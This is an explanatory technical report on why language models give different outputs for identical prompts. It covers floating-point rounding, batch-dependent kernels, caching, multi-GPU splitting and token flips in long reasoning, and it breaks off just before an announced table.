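# Inference nondeterminism and numerical sensitivity in long language model reasoning

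## What can differ when a reasoning model answers the same question twice?

Inference, the running of a trained language model, is nondeterministic when the same model produces different text from the same prompt and settings. Part of the variation is deliberate, since most chat systems pick each word partly at random. The rest arises because processors round the numbers they compute with, and the rounding can differ between two runs of what looks like the same calculation. The variation matters most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. It affects anyone who has to repeat a result, such as a researcher checking a benchmark score or an engineer testing whether an update changed anything.

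In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article for which its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They turned off both random sampling and the model's reasoning mode. The first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) were the same in every reply, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

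Both continuations are true, but the model then chose every later word in the eight replies based on a slightly different preceding text. A trajectory is the full sequence of tokens that a model writes for one prompt. The divergence point of two trajectories is the first position at which they differ, which here is the 103rd token.

### One token at a time

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. Software first splits the prompt into tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives about four characters of English per token as a rule of thumb, and its example sentence "ChatGPT is great!" makes six tokens. The model uses the prompt's tokens to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. A selection rule picks one token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model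 produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates new tokens one at a time, using each new token as input to the next step. The software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step.

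The selection rule needs probabilities. To get them, the software divides each logit z by a number T, the temperature, then exponentiates and rescales so that the results add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 10 and 9. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The logits are divided by T, which is impossible at T = 0, so inference software handles that setting by choosing the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

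At any higher temperature, the software samples the next token. A simple method is to draw a number between 0 and 1. In the example at T = 1, a draw below 0.73 selects the first token. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, which always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same starting value, called the seed.

Temperature 0 or a fixed seed would give the same output every time if the logits depended only on the tokens so far, but in a real system they also depend on other things. If they did depend only on the tokens, greedy decoding would pick the same first token every time, the second step would then start from the same sequence, and so on to the end. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents an inference engine with machine-checked proofs, makes the same argument for sampling. If the logits and the random number generator's state are the same, the token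 and the next state will be too, so the following step will have the same inputs.

Even without rounding differences, a fixed seed may not reproduce an answer if one random number generator serves many requests, because another user's request can consume the draw that this one would have received. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy from an earlier system, CoRun, which ties the generator's state to the request rather than to its slot in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together.

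### Intended randomness and numerical variation

Two replies can therefore differ because the user asked for variety or because the arithmetic gave slightly different results. Gond and colleagues exclude the first case as intentional, since a user who changes the temperature should expect different text. Their work, like this report, is about the variation that remains when the sampling settings and random numbers are the same. The two sources of variation are easy to confuse. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a standard deviation over repeated runs includes both, so a researcher who reads it as the model's own uncertainty may overstate that uncertainty.

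Model providers differ in what they promise. Cohere tells customers that the same seed in consecutive requests will produce the same tokens, though it does not guarantee this across model updates. OpenAI offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. It returns a system fingerprint with each reply, which it describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. Microsoft warns that replies can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match, so something outside the fingerprint must be able to affect them. It adds that requests allowing longer outputs generally vary more. Anthropic similarly warns that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

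Some hosted reasoning models do not let customers request greedy decoding. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reported getting an error when they set the temperature, because the model does not support that parameter. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and related settings. When such a model gives two different replies, an outsider has no simple way to tell whether random sampling or a rounding difference caused the change. This is one reason controlled work on the problem relies on open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves.

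### Rounding, and a sum with two answers

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation. An exponent sets the scale, and a fixed number of fraction bits holds the digits. In a decimal example from Thinking Machines with room for only three digits, the sum of 1230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250.

Three formats matter here. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the fraction. FP16 uses 16 bits, 10 of them for the fraction. BF16 also uses 16 bits, but it has only 7 for the fraction and three more for the exponent than FP16, so it covers about the same range as FP32 in much coarser steps. The steps grow with the size of the number. Neighbouring BF16 values are 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078, apart just above 1.0 and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32.

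Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues show this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose exact sum is 1.0043. In BF16, the next number above 1.0 is about 1.0078, so a result between the two rounds up only if it exceeds 1.0 by more than about 0.0039. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is enough for the final sum to round up to 1.0078. Adding 1.0 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down, so the final sum is 1.0.

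| Format | Fraction bits | Step just above 1.0 | (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | about 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |
| FP16 | 10 | about 0.00098 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| BF16 | 7 | about 0.0078 | 1.0078 | 1.0 |

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c). This is true of FP32 too, even though its two sums agree here. In another example from Yuan and colleagues, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2, changing the order changes the last bits of the FP32 result. Both BF16 sums miss the exact value, one by 0.0035 and the other by 0.0043, so neither order is the correct one, and a disagreement between two runs does not mean that one of them malfunctioned.

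The toy sum somewhat exaggerates the effect of changing the order of addition, because GPUs, which run most of these models, usually keep the running total of a matrix multiplication in FP32 and round to BF16 only when they store the result (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). A different order then changes only the last digits of the total. The stored BF16 value usually stays the same, but if the total is close to a rounding boundary, the change can push it across and shift the stored value by a full BF16 step.

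This kind of addition is a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. A language model performs a great many reductions, across dozens of layers, to compute a single logit.

### Five kinds of sameness

Two requests can be the same in some respects and different in others, so asking whether a system gives the same output twice is too vague. It helps to separate five versions of the question.

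| Kind of sameness | What stays fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Run to run | Everything, other users' requests included | Only the occasion |
| Across batches | The request, the configuration, and how the server splits and caches the request | The number and content of other requests in the batch |
| Across splitting and caching | The request and the configuration | How the server divides the prompt, and which stored results it reuses |
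| Across hardware or GPU counts | The request, the weights and the number format | The GPU model, the number of GPUs, and the programs that suit them |
| Across number formats | The request and the trained model | The precision of storage and arithmetic |

Configuration here means everything about a deployment that can affect rounding: the hardware, number of GPUs, number format, software versions, and kernels (the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU).

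Run-to-run determinism is the minimum, because a system without it cannot reliably have any of the other kinds. Most inference software comes close to it, but not all of it is fully deterministic. Qi and colleagues ran one prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 GPU with the default attention kernel, using greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and the token sequences differed between runs. At step 280, one logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, a difference of exactly one BF16 step at that size, and two competing tokens swapped places in the ranking.

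Batch invariance is a stricter requirement than determinism because results must stay the same even as other customers' requests change the batch. Cankaya points out that a computation can be deterministic without being batch-invariant. It then returns the same bits whenever the batch size is the same, but different bits when the batch size changes. The server's operator can reproduce a result by keeping the batch size fixed, but a customer, who cannot see or control the batch, cannot reliably do so.

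Within a single request, a server may process a long prompt in several chunks or reuse the KV cache from an earlier request with the same opening. In a conversation, the model computes its first reply token by token during decode, and the server may later process that reply in bulk as part of the next prompt. The reductions may differ in each case even though the tokens are identical. Qin and colleagues test batching, chunking, prefill against decode, and reuse of a cached opening separately, because passing one test does not guarantee passing the others.

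Changing the hardware usually changes the kernels, and sometimes also the order of addition built into the chip. The number of GPUs matters when engineers use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's computation across several GPUs and adds up their partial results. Software versions matter too. According to the *Reproducibility* page of its manual, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, gives reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version, even with its reproducible settings.

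An FP32 logit will rarely equal a BF16 logit bit for bit, so it makes more sense to check whether the two formats produce the same tokens, or at least the same answer.

Qin and colleagues' definition of deterministic inference covers the first three rows of the table. Under a fixed configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must produce bitwise identical logits, and identical tokens, at every output position that both reach, even if one run stops early. Comparing logits is stricter than comparing text, because two runs can produce the same text from different logits. The definition does not require correct answers, so a system that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it.

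### Why long reasoning is a special case

A model that replies "Paris" chooses only one or two tokens, but a reasoning model may choose tens of thousands before it reaches the answer that is graded. Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models up to 32,768 output tokens per problem and their non-reasoning models up to 2,048.

Numerical variation that is too rare to notice in short replies can make a long reply unlikely to repeat exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the token at each step, independently of the other steps. A reply of 2,048 tokens would then be unchanged about 81% of the time, and one of 32,768 tokens about 4% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and they are not equally fragile, because a small disturbance matters only where two tokens have nearly equal scores.

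Two quite different chains of reasoning can end at the same number, and graders of mathematics problems typically read only the final result. As Yuan and colleagues note, replacing "the" with "that" need not make a correct solution wrong. But a changed word early in a derivation can also lead the model to a different method, with thousands of choices left to make before it reaches an answer.

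## Why does a server compute different numbers for the same prompt?

Thinking Machines argues that the usual explanation of nondeterminism, which it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, is mostly wrong. A GPU adds numbers on a hundred or more cores in parallel. Under the hypothesis, each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, and the cores finish in a slightly different order each time. Rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition, so the logits would vary randomly too.

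### The race between cores

The order of addition can vary at random only when a computation uses atomic adds, which let many cores add to the same number without overwriting each other. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is counted, but not the order. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran an atomic-add matrix multiplication 50 times on identical inputs for each combination of six matrix shapes and three GPU models. In 15 of the 18 combinations, every run gave a different result.

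The effect is real, but a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns a sequence of tokens into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. Gond and colleagues also report that the forward pass uses no atomic reductions. Programmers can avoid atomic adds in two ways. If a batch contains enough separate sums to keep every core busy, each core can compute whole sums by itself. Otherwise, several cores can each add up a fixed share of one sum, say 20 of its 100 numbers, and a final step adds the partial sums in a fixed order. This causes almost no slowdown. In Cooper and colleagues' test, the fixed-order version gave the same result in all 50 runs and was 4.2% faster than the atomic version at the median. According to Thinking Machines, only one common operation in language models becomes much slower without atomic adds, and it is a step in training.

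To support its case, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two random BF16 matrices 1,000 times, and every result matched the first bit for bit. Under the hypothesis, some results should have differed, because the GPU ran its threads concurrently and rounded its sums.

Whole inference engines can also reproduce their output exactly. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested two engines, vLLM and llama.cpp, on 80 multi-step tool-calling tasks. The tasks were run twice in each of ten set-ups, one request at a time, with greedy decoding and no reuse of caches from earlier requests. All 277,280 tokens and their log-probabilities matched between the two runs.

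The rebuttal does not cover every kernel. As the previous section described, Qi and colleagues saw one prompt diverge between runs on an H100 while it was alone in its batch. Thinking Machines also concedes that most, but not all, common matrix multiplication programs repeat exactly. But a random race cannot explain why servers whose kernels do repeat exactly still give users different answers.

### From server load to a rounded sum

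Thinking Machines instead traces the variation to other people's requests. A server processes requests together in batches, which get larger as it handles more requests. The batch size sets the shape of the matrices the GPU multiplies, and the software library picks the fastest strategy for that shape. Each core can compute whole sums alone when there are many requests, but with few requests this would leave some cores idle, so the library may split each sum across several cores. The numbers are then added in a different order, so the total rounds differently.

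Nothing in this chain is random, but it looks random to a user, who cannot see the rest of the batch. Gond and colleagues explain that only the amount of work in the batch affects how the GPU carries out a token's sums, and that the values in other requests play no part in them. The problem also affects servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPU chips, because they batch requests too.

A second short program from Thinking Machines shows the effect. It multiplies a 2,048-row matrix by a second matrix, then multiplies only the first row by that second matrix. The two results for that row should be equal, but their entries differ by as much as 1669.25. Running the program again on the same GPU and software gives 1669.25 again.

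That gap is far larger than the differences that arise in a model's layers, which do not normally multiply numbers like these. The inputs run in even steps from −1000 to 1000, so a single product can reach a million. Each entry of the answer is a sum of 4,096 products, and if the GPU adds them in sequence, the running total can climb to about a billion before later terms of the opposite sign bring it back below two million. Neighbouring FP32 numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so a lot of rounding error builds up on the way. Even so, the gap is only about 0.1% of the largest entries.

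Small differences of this kind are routine, however. Cooper and colleagues used cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, to compute the same row at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. For every matrix shape and GPU they tried, the row's result at all eleven larger batch sizes differed bitwise from its result at batch size 1.

A server can change the order of addition within a request even when that request has the GPU to itself. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) is therefore too narrow in naming batch size as the factor that makes a model nondeterministic on a single GPU.

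### Splitting the work

Two of the mechanisms behind the batch effect are specific to matrix multiplication. The first is split-K, which divides each sum of K products into parts that different cores can compute. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 1,024 × 1,024 result is cut into 64 tiles of 128 × 128. That is enough for 64 cores, but the H100 that Cooper and colleagues used has 114. Splitting the sums lets the kernel use the idle cores. When Cooper and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, they got five different results for every matrix shape they tested.

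A second cause is the choice of tensor-core instruction. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and the instructions for different block sizes may add numbers in different orders. A batch of 32 would waste most of an instruction built for 256, so a fast kernel switches to a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

Attention, the step in which a model draws on all the earlier tokens, can also have its sums split. These sums run over the KV cache, so they get longer as the answer does. During decode, each request supplies only one new token at a time, which leaves little to do in parallel, so kernels commonly divide the cache among several cores. A cache of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. Some schedulers size the parts based on how many cores would otherwise be idle, so a busy server and a quiet one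 can divide the same cache differently. Splitting the cache is hard to avoid in long reasoning, because a single request with a very long cache can otherwise take a long time to process.

Processing a prompt in chunks also changes the grouping, and the chunk size can depend on load. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately, as one of vLLM's kernels does. A 128-token prompt processed at once fills four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are already cached, they take up three blocks and the remaining 48 take up two, so the same numbers are grouped into five blocks instead of four.

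### What the server remembers

Prefix reuse has a similar effect, but the trigger is an earlier request, from which the server takes the KV cache for a shared opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* isolated this effect by processing requests one at a time and changing only whether reuse was on. The model's trajectory changed in 36.2% to 91.2% of tasks, depending on the set-up. The researchers attribute this to a changed order of addition, though they did not inspect the kernels to confirm it.

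They also found a second cache in llama.cpp, on by default, that keeps whole conversations and retrieves whichever one best matches the new prompt. In one set-up, they ran 80 tasks twice in a row on the same server. Only 1 task differed between the two passes with this cache off, compared with 31 with it on. When they restored the cache to the same state before each request, the answers repeated exactly. The server was therefore deterministic given its history, which is not part of a user's request.

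Qin and colleagues tested these variations separately in the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine, on one H200 GPU. The table gives the number of comparisons in which every logit matched bit for bit.

| What changed | vLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 177 of 296 | 156 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 81 of 296 |
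| Prompt chunks | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
| Prefill instead of decode | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Prefix reuse | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Many of these mismatches may not have changed a token. Processing the same tokens in prefill instead of decode was more disruptive than batching, altering the logits in at least 84% of comparisons for every engine and model.

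### Different machines and software

Large models often run on several GPUs at once. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, explain why the number of GPUs matters under tensor parallelism. Some layers give each GPU its own columns of the weight matrix. Each GPU then computes complete sums, and their number makes no difference. Other layers divide the sums themselves:

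XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

Here X is the layer's input, W its weights and C the number of GPUs. Each GPU sums its share of the products, and a further step adds the C partial results. Two GPUs split a sum of 4,096 products into two sums of 2,048, while four GPUs split it into four sums of 1,024, so the rounding differs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues got different outputs with one, two, four and eight GPUs, and accuracy varied by more than 4%. The method used to add the partial results can also introduce batch effects. Gond and colleagues note that in the common ring method, even a token's position in the batch affects the order of addition.

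Replacing one GPU model with another changes the arithmetic in two ways. First, the library may pick a different kernel, partly because the number of cores differs. For the same matrix shape, one common rule for split-K gives 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100. Second, the tensor cores differ between generations in ways that Nvidia does not officially document. Cooper and colleagues ran the same tensor-core program on all three GPUs. The A100 and L40S agreed in all nine test cases, and the H100 differed from both in all nine because it uses a different instruction. With cuBLAS in FP32, none of seven test cases gave the same bits on all three GPUs, though the differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output.

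Software upgrades can change which kernels a server runs, even on the same hardware. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against deterministic inference, lists driver and library updates among the causes of numerical variation. A restart may also change the kernels, because some software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search three times on one A100, the selected version changed for one of nine matrix shapes. If the versions split their sums differently, the rounding changes too.

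Differences between machines can also come from the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so Cooper and colleagues at first gave the model slightly different prompts on different days, and the result looked like a hardware effect. They then used the same date in every prompt.

Users of a hosted service can do little about most of these causes, but its operators can control many of them.

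| Source | Trigger | User of a hosted service | Operator of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-K and tensor-core instructions | Batch size, which follows load | Cannot see or control it | Can fix the batch size or use one kernel throughout |
| Split attention | Length of the cache and number of requests | Cannot see or control it | Can turn splitting off, at a cost in speed |
| Prompt chunks | A long prompt, and the limit on tokens per step | Knows the prompt's length but not the chunks | Can set the limit |
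| Prefix reuse | An earlier request with the same opening | Can control it only if the service offers a setting | Can turn it off; llama.cpp also reports how many tokens came from the cache |
| Tensor parallelism | Number of GPUs | Cannot see or control it | Can keep the number fixed |
| GPU model | The machine that receives the request | Cannot see or control it | Can use one model only |
| Upgrades | New drivers, libraries or engine versions | May see a changed identifier, such as OpenAI's fingerprint | Can stay on one version |

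### A switch between experts

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights, and a tiny change in one layer usually remains small in the next. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights, called experts, in each of its layers. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring ones process it. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can change which one is selected. The token then goes through different weights, and the resulting change can be much larger than the rounding difference that caused it.

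Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, loaded the same weights into vLLM and a program used for training, then compared the two at 6,000 positions in the model's answers. The model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, uses four experts per token in each of 24 layers. The two programs picked different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per position, and they agreed in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of positions. Among the most likely next tokens, 9.87% of the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5, compared with 0.003% in a dense model.

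Switched experts probably do not explain all of the variation. Even when both programs used all the same experts for the current token, the log-probabilities varied about three times as much as in the dense model. Different experts for earlier tokens may have caused some of that, but Yu and colleagues could not test this without forcing both programs to use the same experts. Their comparison is also more severe than what most users would face, because two separate programs differ in more ways than one server does at two levels of load.

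### A thousand answers to one prompt

Qwen3-235B, the model to which Thinking Machines sent its Feynman prompt 1,000 times, is also a mixture-of-experts model. Its replies, of up to 1,000 tokens each, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The replies first split at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

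When Thinking Machines switched to kernels designed to add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic, rather than cores finishing in a random order, caused the variation in this case. The count of 80 is harder to generalise because it comes from one prompt, with reasoning mode off and replies far shorter than a reasoning model's.

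## How does a rounding difference change a token, and does higher precision prevent it?

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because in greedy decoding a small error matters only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. A change in the chosen token caused by a numerical difference is called a token flip.

### When a rival overtakes the leader

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip. Let z(a) be the logit of the leading token in one run and z(b) the logit of a rival. In a second run, rounding shifts these logits by e(a) and e(b). The rival overtakes the leader when z(b) + e(b) is greater than z(a) + e(a), or, rearranged:

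e(b) − e(a) > z(a) − z(b)

Greedy decoding picks a different token if any other token in the vocabulary meets this condition. For the second-ranked token, the right-hand side is the top-two margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits.

Suppose the top two logits are 20.0 and 19.9. If rounding raises both by 0.5, the margin between them is still 0.1 and the token stays the same. If rounding lowers the higher logit by 0.06 and raises the other by 0.06, they become 19.94 and 19.96, and the token changes because the combined shift of 0.12 exceeds the margin. The token cannot change if the margin is more than twice the largest error in any logit.

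The condition assumes that one token has a higher logit than all the others. When two tokens tie for the highest logit, the software follows a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the lower ID, and even the slightest difference in favour of the other token can change the choice. Exact ties are common in BF16 because its values are coarsely spaced, so two logits that differ by less than one step often round to the same value.

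Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities from a real flip, where two BF16 runs produced the same text until the first continued with "know" and the second with "have". The table also shows each token's logit relative to that of "need", calculated from the probabilities.

| Token | Probability, run 1 | Logit relative to "need", run 1 | Probability, run 2 | Logit relative to "need", run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
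| know | 49.75% | 2.75 | 46.64% | 2.62 |
| have | 43.91% | 2.63 | 46.65% | 2.62 |
| need | 3.18% | 0 | 3.39% | 0 |
| 'm | 2.47% | −0.25 | 2.63% | −0.25 |
| 've | 0.49% | −1.87 | 0.52% | −1.87 |

At temperature 1, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the logits, so the probabilities are enough to calculate that difference. In the first run, the gap between "know" and "have" is ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, and one BF16 step is exactly 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32. This reading is an inference because Yuan and colleagues do not give the logits, but every gap in the table is within 0.01 of a multiple of 0.125. The logit for "know" apparently fell by one step relative to the other four, which tied it with "have", and "have" was chosen.

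### Why a fixed seed does not protect a trajectory

A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, but rounding can still change the probabilities. A simple sampler places the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It then draws a random number u and picks the token whose stretch contains it. The k-th stretch ends at the cumulative probability

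C_k = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k

so the sampler picks token k when u is at least C_(k−1) and less than C_k. In a second run, rounding moves each boundary slightly, from C_k to C′_k. The token changes exactly when u falls in the sliver between the old and new positions of a boundary. The chance of this is at most the combined length of all the slivers.

In the example from Yuan and colleagues, if the tokens lie on the line in the table's order, the boundary between "know" and "have" moves from 0.4975 to 0.4664. A draw of 0.48 then gives "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Across all the boundaries, nearly 4% of draws would change the token. This assumes that both runs list the tokens in the same order. Some samplers sort them by probability first, and if that swapped "know" and "have", about nine draws in ten would give a different token.

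Rounding can therefore change the token chosen by greedy decoding only at near-ties, but it has a small chance of changing a sampled token wherever two or more tokens have non-negligible probability. In the earlier example of two tokens with logits of 10 and 9, if rounding lowers the first logit by 0.0625 (one BF16 step at that size), the first token's probability drops from 73.1% to 71.9%. Greedy decoding still picks the first token, but a sampler that draws the random number 0.725 in both runs picks the first token before the change and the second after it.

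These small risks add up over a long answer, as they do in greedy decoding. After the first changed token, the seed still produces the same random numbers, but the software applies them to probabilities for a different text.

### How far the probabilities move

*Beyond Reproducibility* measures these movements directly. The study ran ten questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, in batches of 2 to 16 alongside other questions. It ran each configuration 50 times in BF16, with four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of accelerator. It compared probabilities only up to the first token that differed, so every comparison used the same preceding text.

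The logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities did not. They varied noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The formula that converts logits to probabilities accounts for this. With two tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability p by about

p(1 − p) × (change in the gap)

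A change of 0.125 moves a probability of 50% by about 3.1 percentage points, which is roughly what happened to "know". It moves a probability of 99% by only about 0.12 points.

Token probabilities rarely changed much between runs. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The 90% figure is weak evidence of stability, because most of those ten tokens had probabilities close to zero and could hardly move. The amount of variation was similar across all four models, including one reasoning model, and across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. *Beyond Reproducibility* concludes that models differ in sensitivity because some write longer answers or face more open choices, and that one run's probabilities might be enough to estimate a model's sensitivity.

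The effect of batch size is less clear. Variation grew with batch size in these tests, but Yuan and colleagues found slightly less variation at a batch size of 32 than at 8. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at each fixed batch size, whereas these tests compared repeated runs on a single GPU.

Du and colleagues mention another way to describe this variation, the "background temperature" of Messina and Scotta (2026), which expresses the effect of rounding at temperature 0 as a degree of randomness. The comparison with ordinary temperature is limited because a rounding difference can change which token is most likely, while raising the temperature only brings the probabilities closer together.

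### Near-ties in BF16 and FP16

To study token flips, Du and colleagues ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters with greedy decoding in both BF16 and FP16. They used the same GPU for both formats and processed one prompt at a time. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, so any difference came from the format. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats, even though most answers were limited to 256 tokens.

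Switching formats is a harsher test than changing the batch size, because the two formats also round the model's weights differently. The 100% figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and reflects more than ordinary rounding, because the model's intermediate values became unstable in FP16 and were sometimes not valid numbers. The other five models ranged from 49% to 82%.

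The most detailed test of individual flips used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The two formats gave different text for 59 of them. At the step where the texts first differed, the top two BF16 logits were exactly tied in 30 of the 59 cases. The median margin between the top two logits must therefore be zero, as one of the paper's tables reports, although a chart in the paper shows about 10⁻⁵. At comparison steps in the 41 problems where the texts matched, the median margin was about 5.9.

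Some of this contrast is unavoidable, since small errors can flip the top token only when the margin is small, and most steps have a clear leader. The more informative result is that the errors were about the same size in both groups. Du and colleagues compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and found that they differed between formats no more at the diverging steps than at the others. The part of the error that changed the gap between the top two tokens averaged 0.025 in the diverging group and 0.026 in the matching group.

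They also tested a simple rule based on the flip condition, which predicts a flip when the error in the gap is larger than the margin. The rule was right at 88% of steps for TinyLlama and 89% for Qwen2.5-3B. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right at 63% and 55% of steps, respectively.

If the condition holds, a coarser format should also cause flips at larger margins. Du and colleagues tested this with an 8-bit format, FP8, in a version with only three fraction bits. They used it only for the final projection, the matrix multiplication that turns the last hidden state into logits. The median margin at the first flip rose from zero to 0.0625 for TinyLlama and 0.125 for Qwen2.5-3B.

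Reasoning models seem to produce more of these near-ties. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between these models' top two token probabilities was often minimal. In Du and colleagues' tests, reasoning models had 1.7 times as many steps with a margin below 0.001 as chat models of the same size. That ratio is only a rough guide because some of the models compared had the FP16 fault described above.

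### Where the error becomes decisive

An error could build up gradually through the layers until it changes the token, or it could become decisive only near the end. To find out which, Du and colleagues tested the 34 of TinyLlama's 59 flips that still occurred when they recomputed the whole preceding text in a single pass. For each flip, they ran the model in BF16, replaced the hidden state at one point with the one from the FP16 run, and let BF16 arithmetic finish the calculation. If the differences up to that point had caused the flip, the model should now choose the FP16 token.

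| Where the FP16 values went in | Chose the FP16 token | Kept the BF16 token |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 29% | 71% |
| Five layers from the 1st to the 21st | 29% to 47% | 53% to 71% |
| After the 22nd and last layer | 65% | 26% |
| After the final normalisation | 71% | 21% |

The success rate does not rise steadily over the first 21 layers, but it jumps at the last layer. With only 34 cases, the differences among the earlier layers are a few prompts each and probably mean little.

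A second experiment, with similar results, applied the final projection to the hidden state after each layer to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. The two formats agreed on the leading token in at least 93% of prompts at every earlier layer that the paper reports. But the model took more layers to reach its final choice on the prompts that later diverged. After 21 layers, the leading token was already the final choice in 90% of the matching prompts and only 39% of the diverging ones.

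Du and colleagues conclude that the flip happens at the final projection. Their transplants support a slightly broader claim, that small differences in the projection's input are usually enough to decide the token. When the transplant came after the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state, only the projection remained in BF16, yet 71% of cases switched to the FP16 token. The projection's own rounding seems to explain the 21% that kept the BF16 token.

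The other 25 of the 59 flips disappeared when the researchers recomputed the preceding text in one pass, so they depended on small differences that earlier tokens had left in the KV cache during decode. To test this, the researchers swapped the caches for all 59 prompts. Giving the BF16 model the FP16 cache switched 47.5% of the choices to the FP16 token, and the reverse swap switched 35.6% to the BF16 token. A correction that changes only the current step therefore cannot undo every flip.

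### Computing everything in FP32

The most direct remedy is to use smaller rounding steps. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring FP32 values are about 0.0000019 apart, which is 65,536 times closer than in BF16. Exact ties become very unlikely, and rounding can change which token ranks first only when the top scores are extremely close.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with 12 configurations that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In one test, they ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 500 competition problems of the MATH500 benchmark. In the main text, they report that outputs differed on over 90% of problems in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. A fuller table in the appendix gives 99.6% and 5.8%. Both sets of figures show that FP32 removed most of the differences.

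The next table shows the share of problems with any difference among the 12 configurations for two models from the Llama family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not. AIME'24 is a set of 30 contest mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

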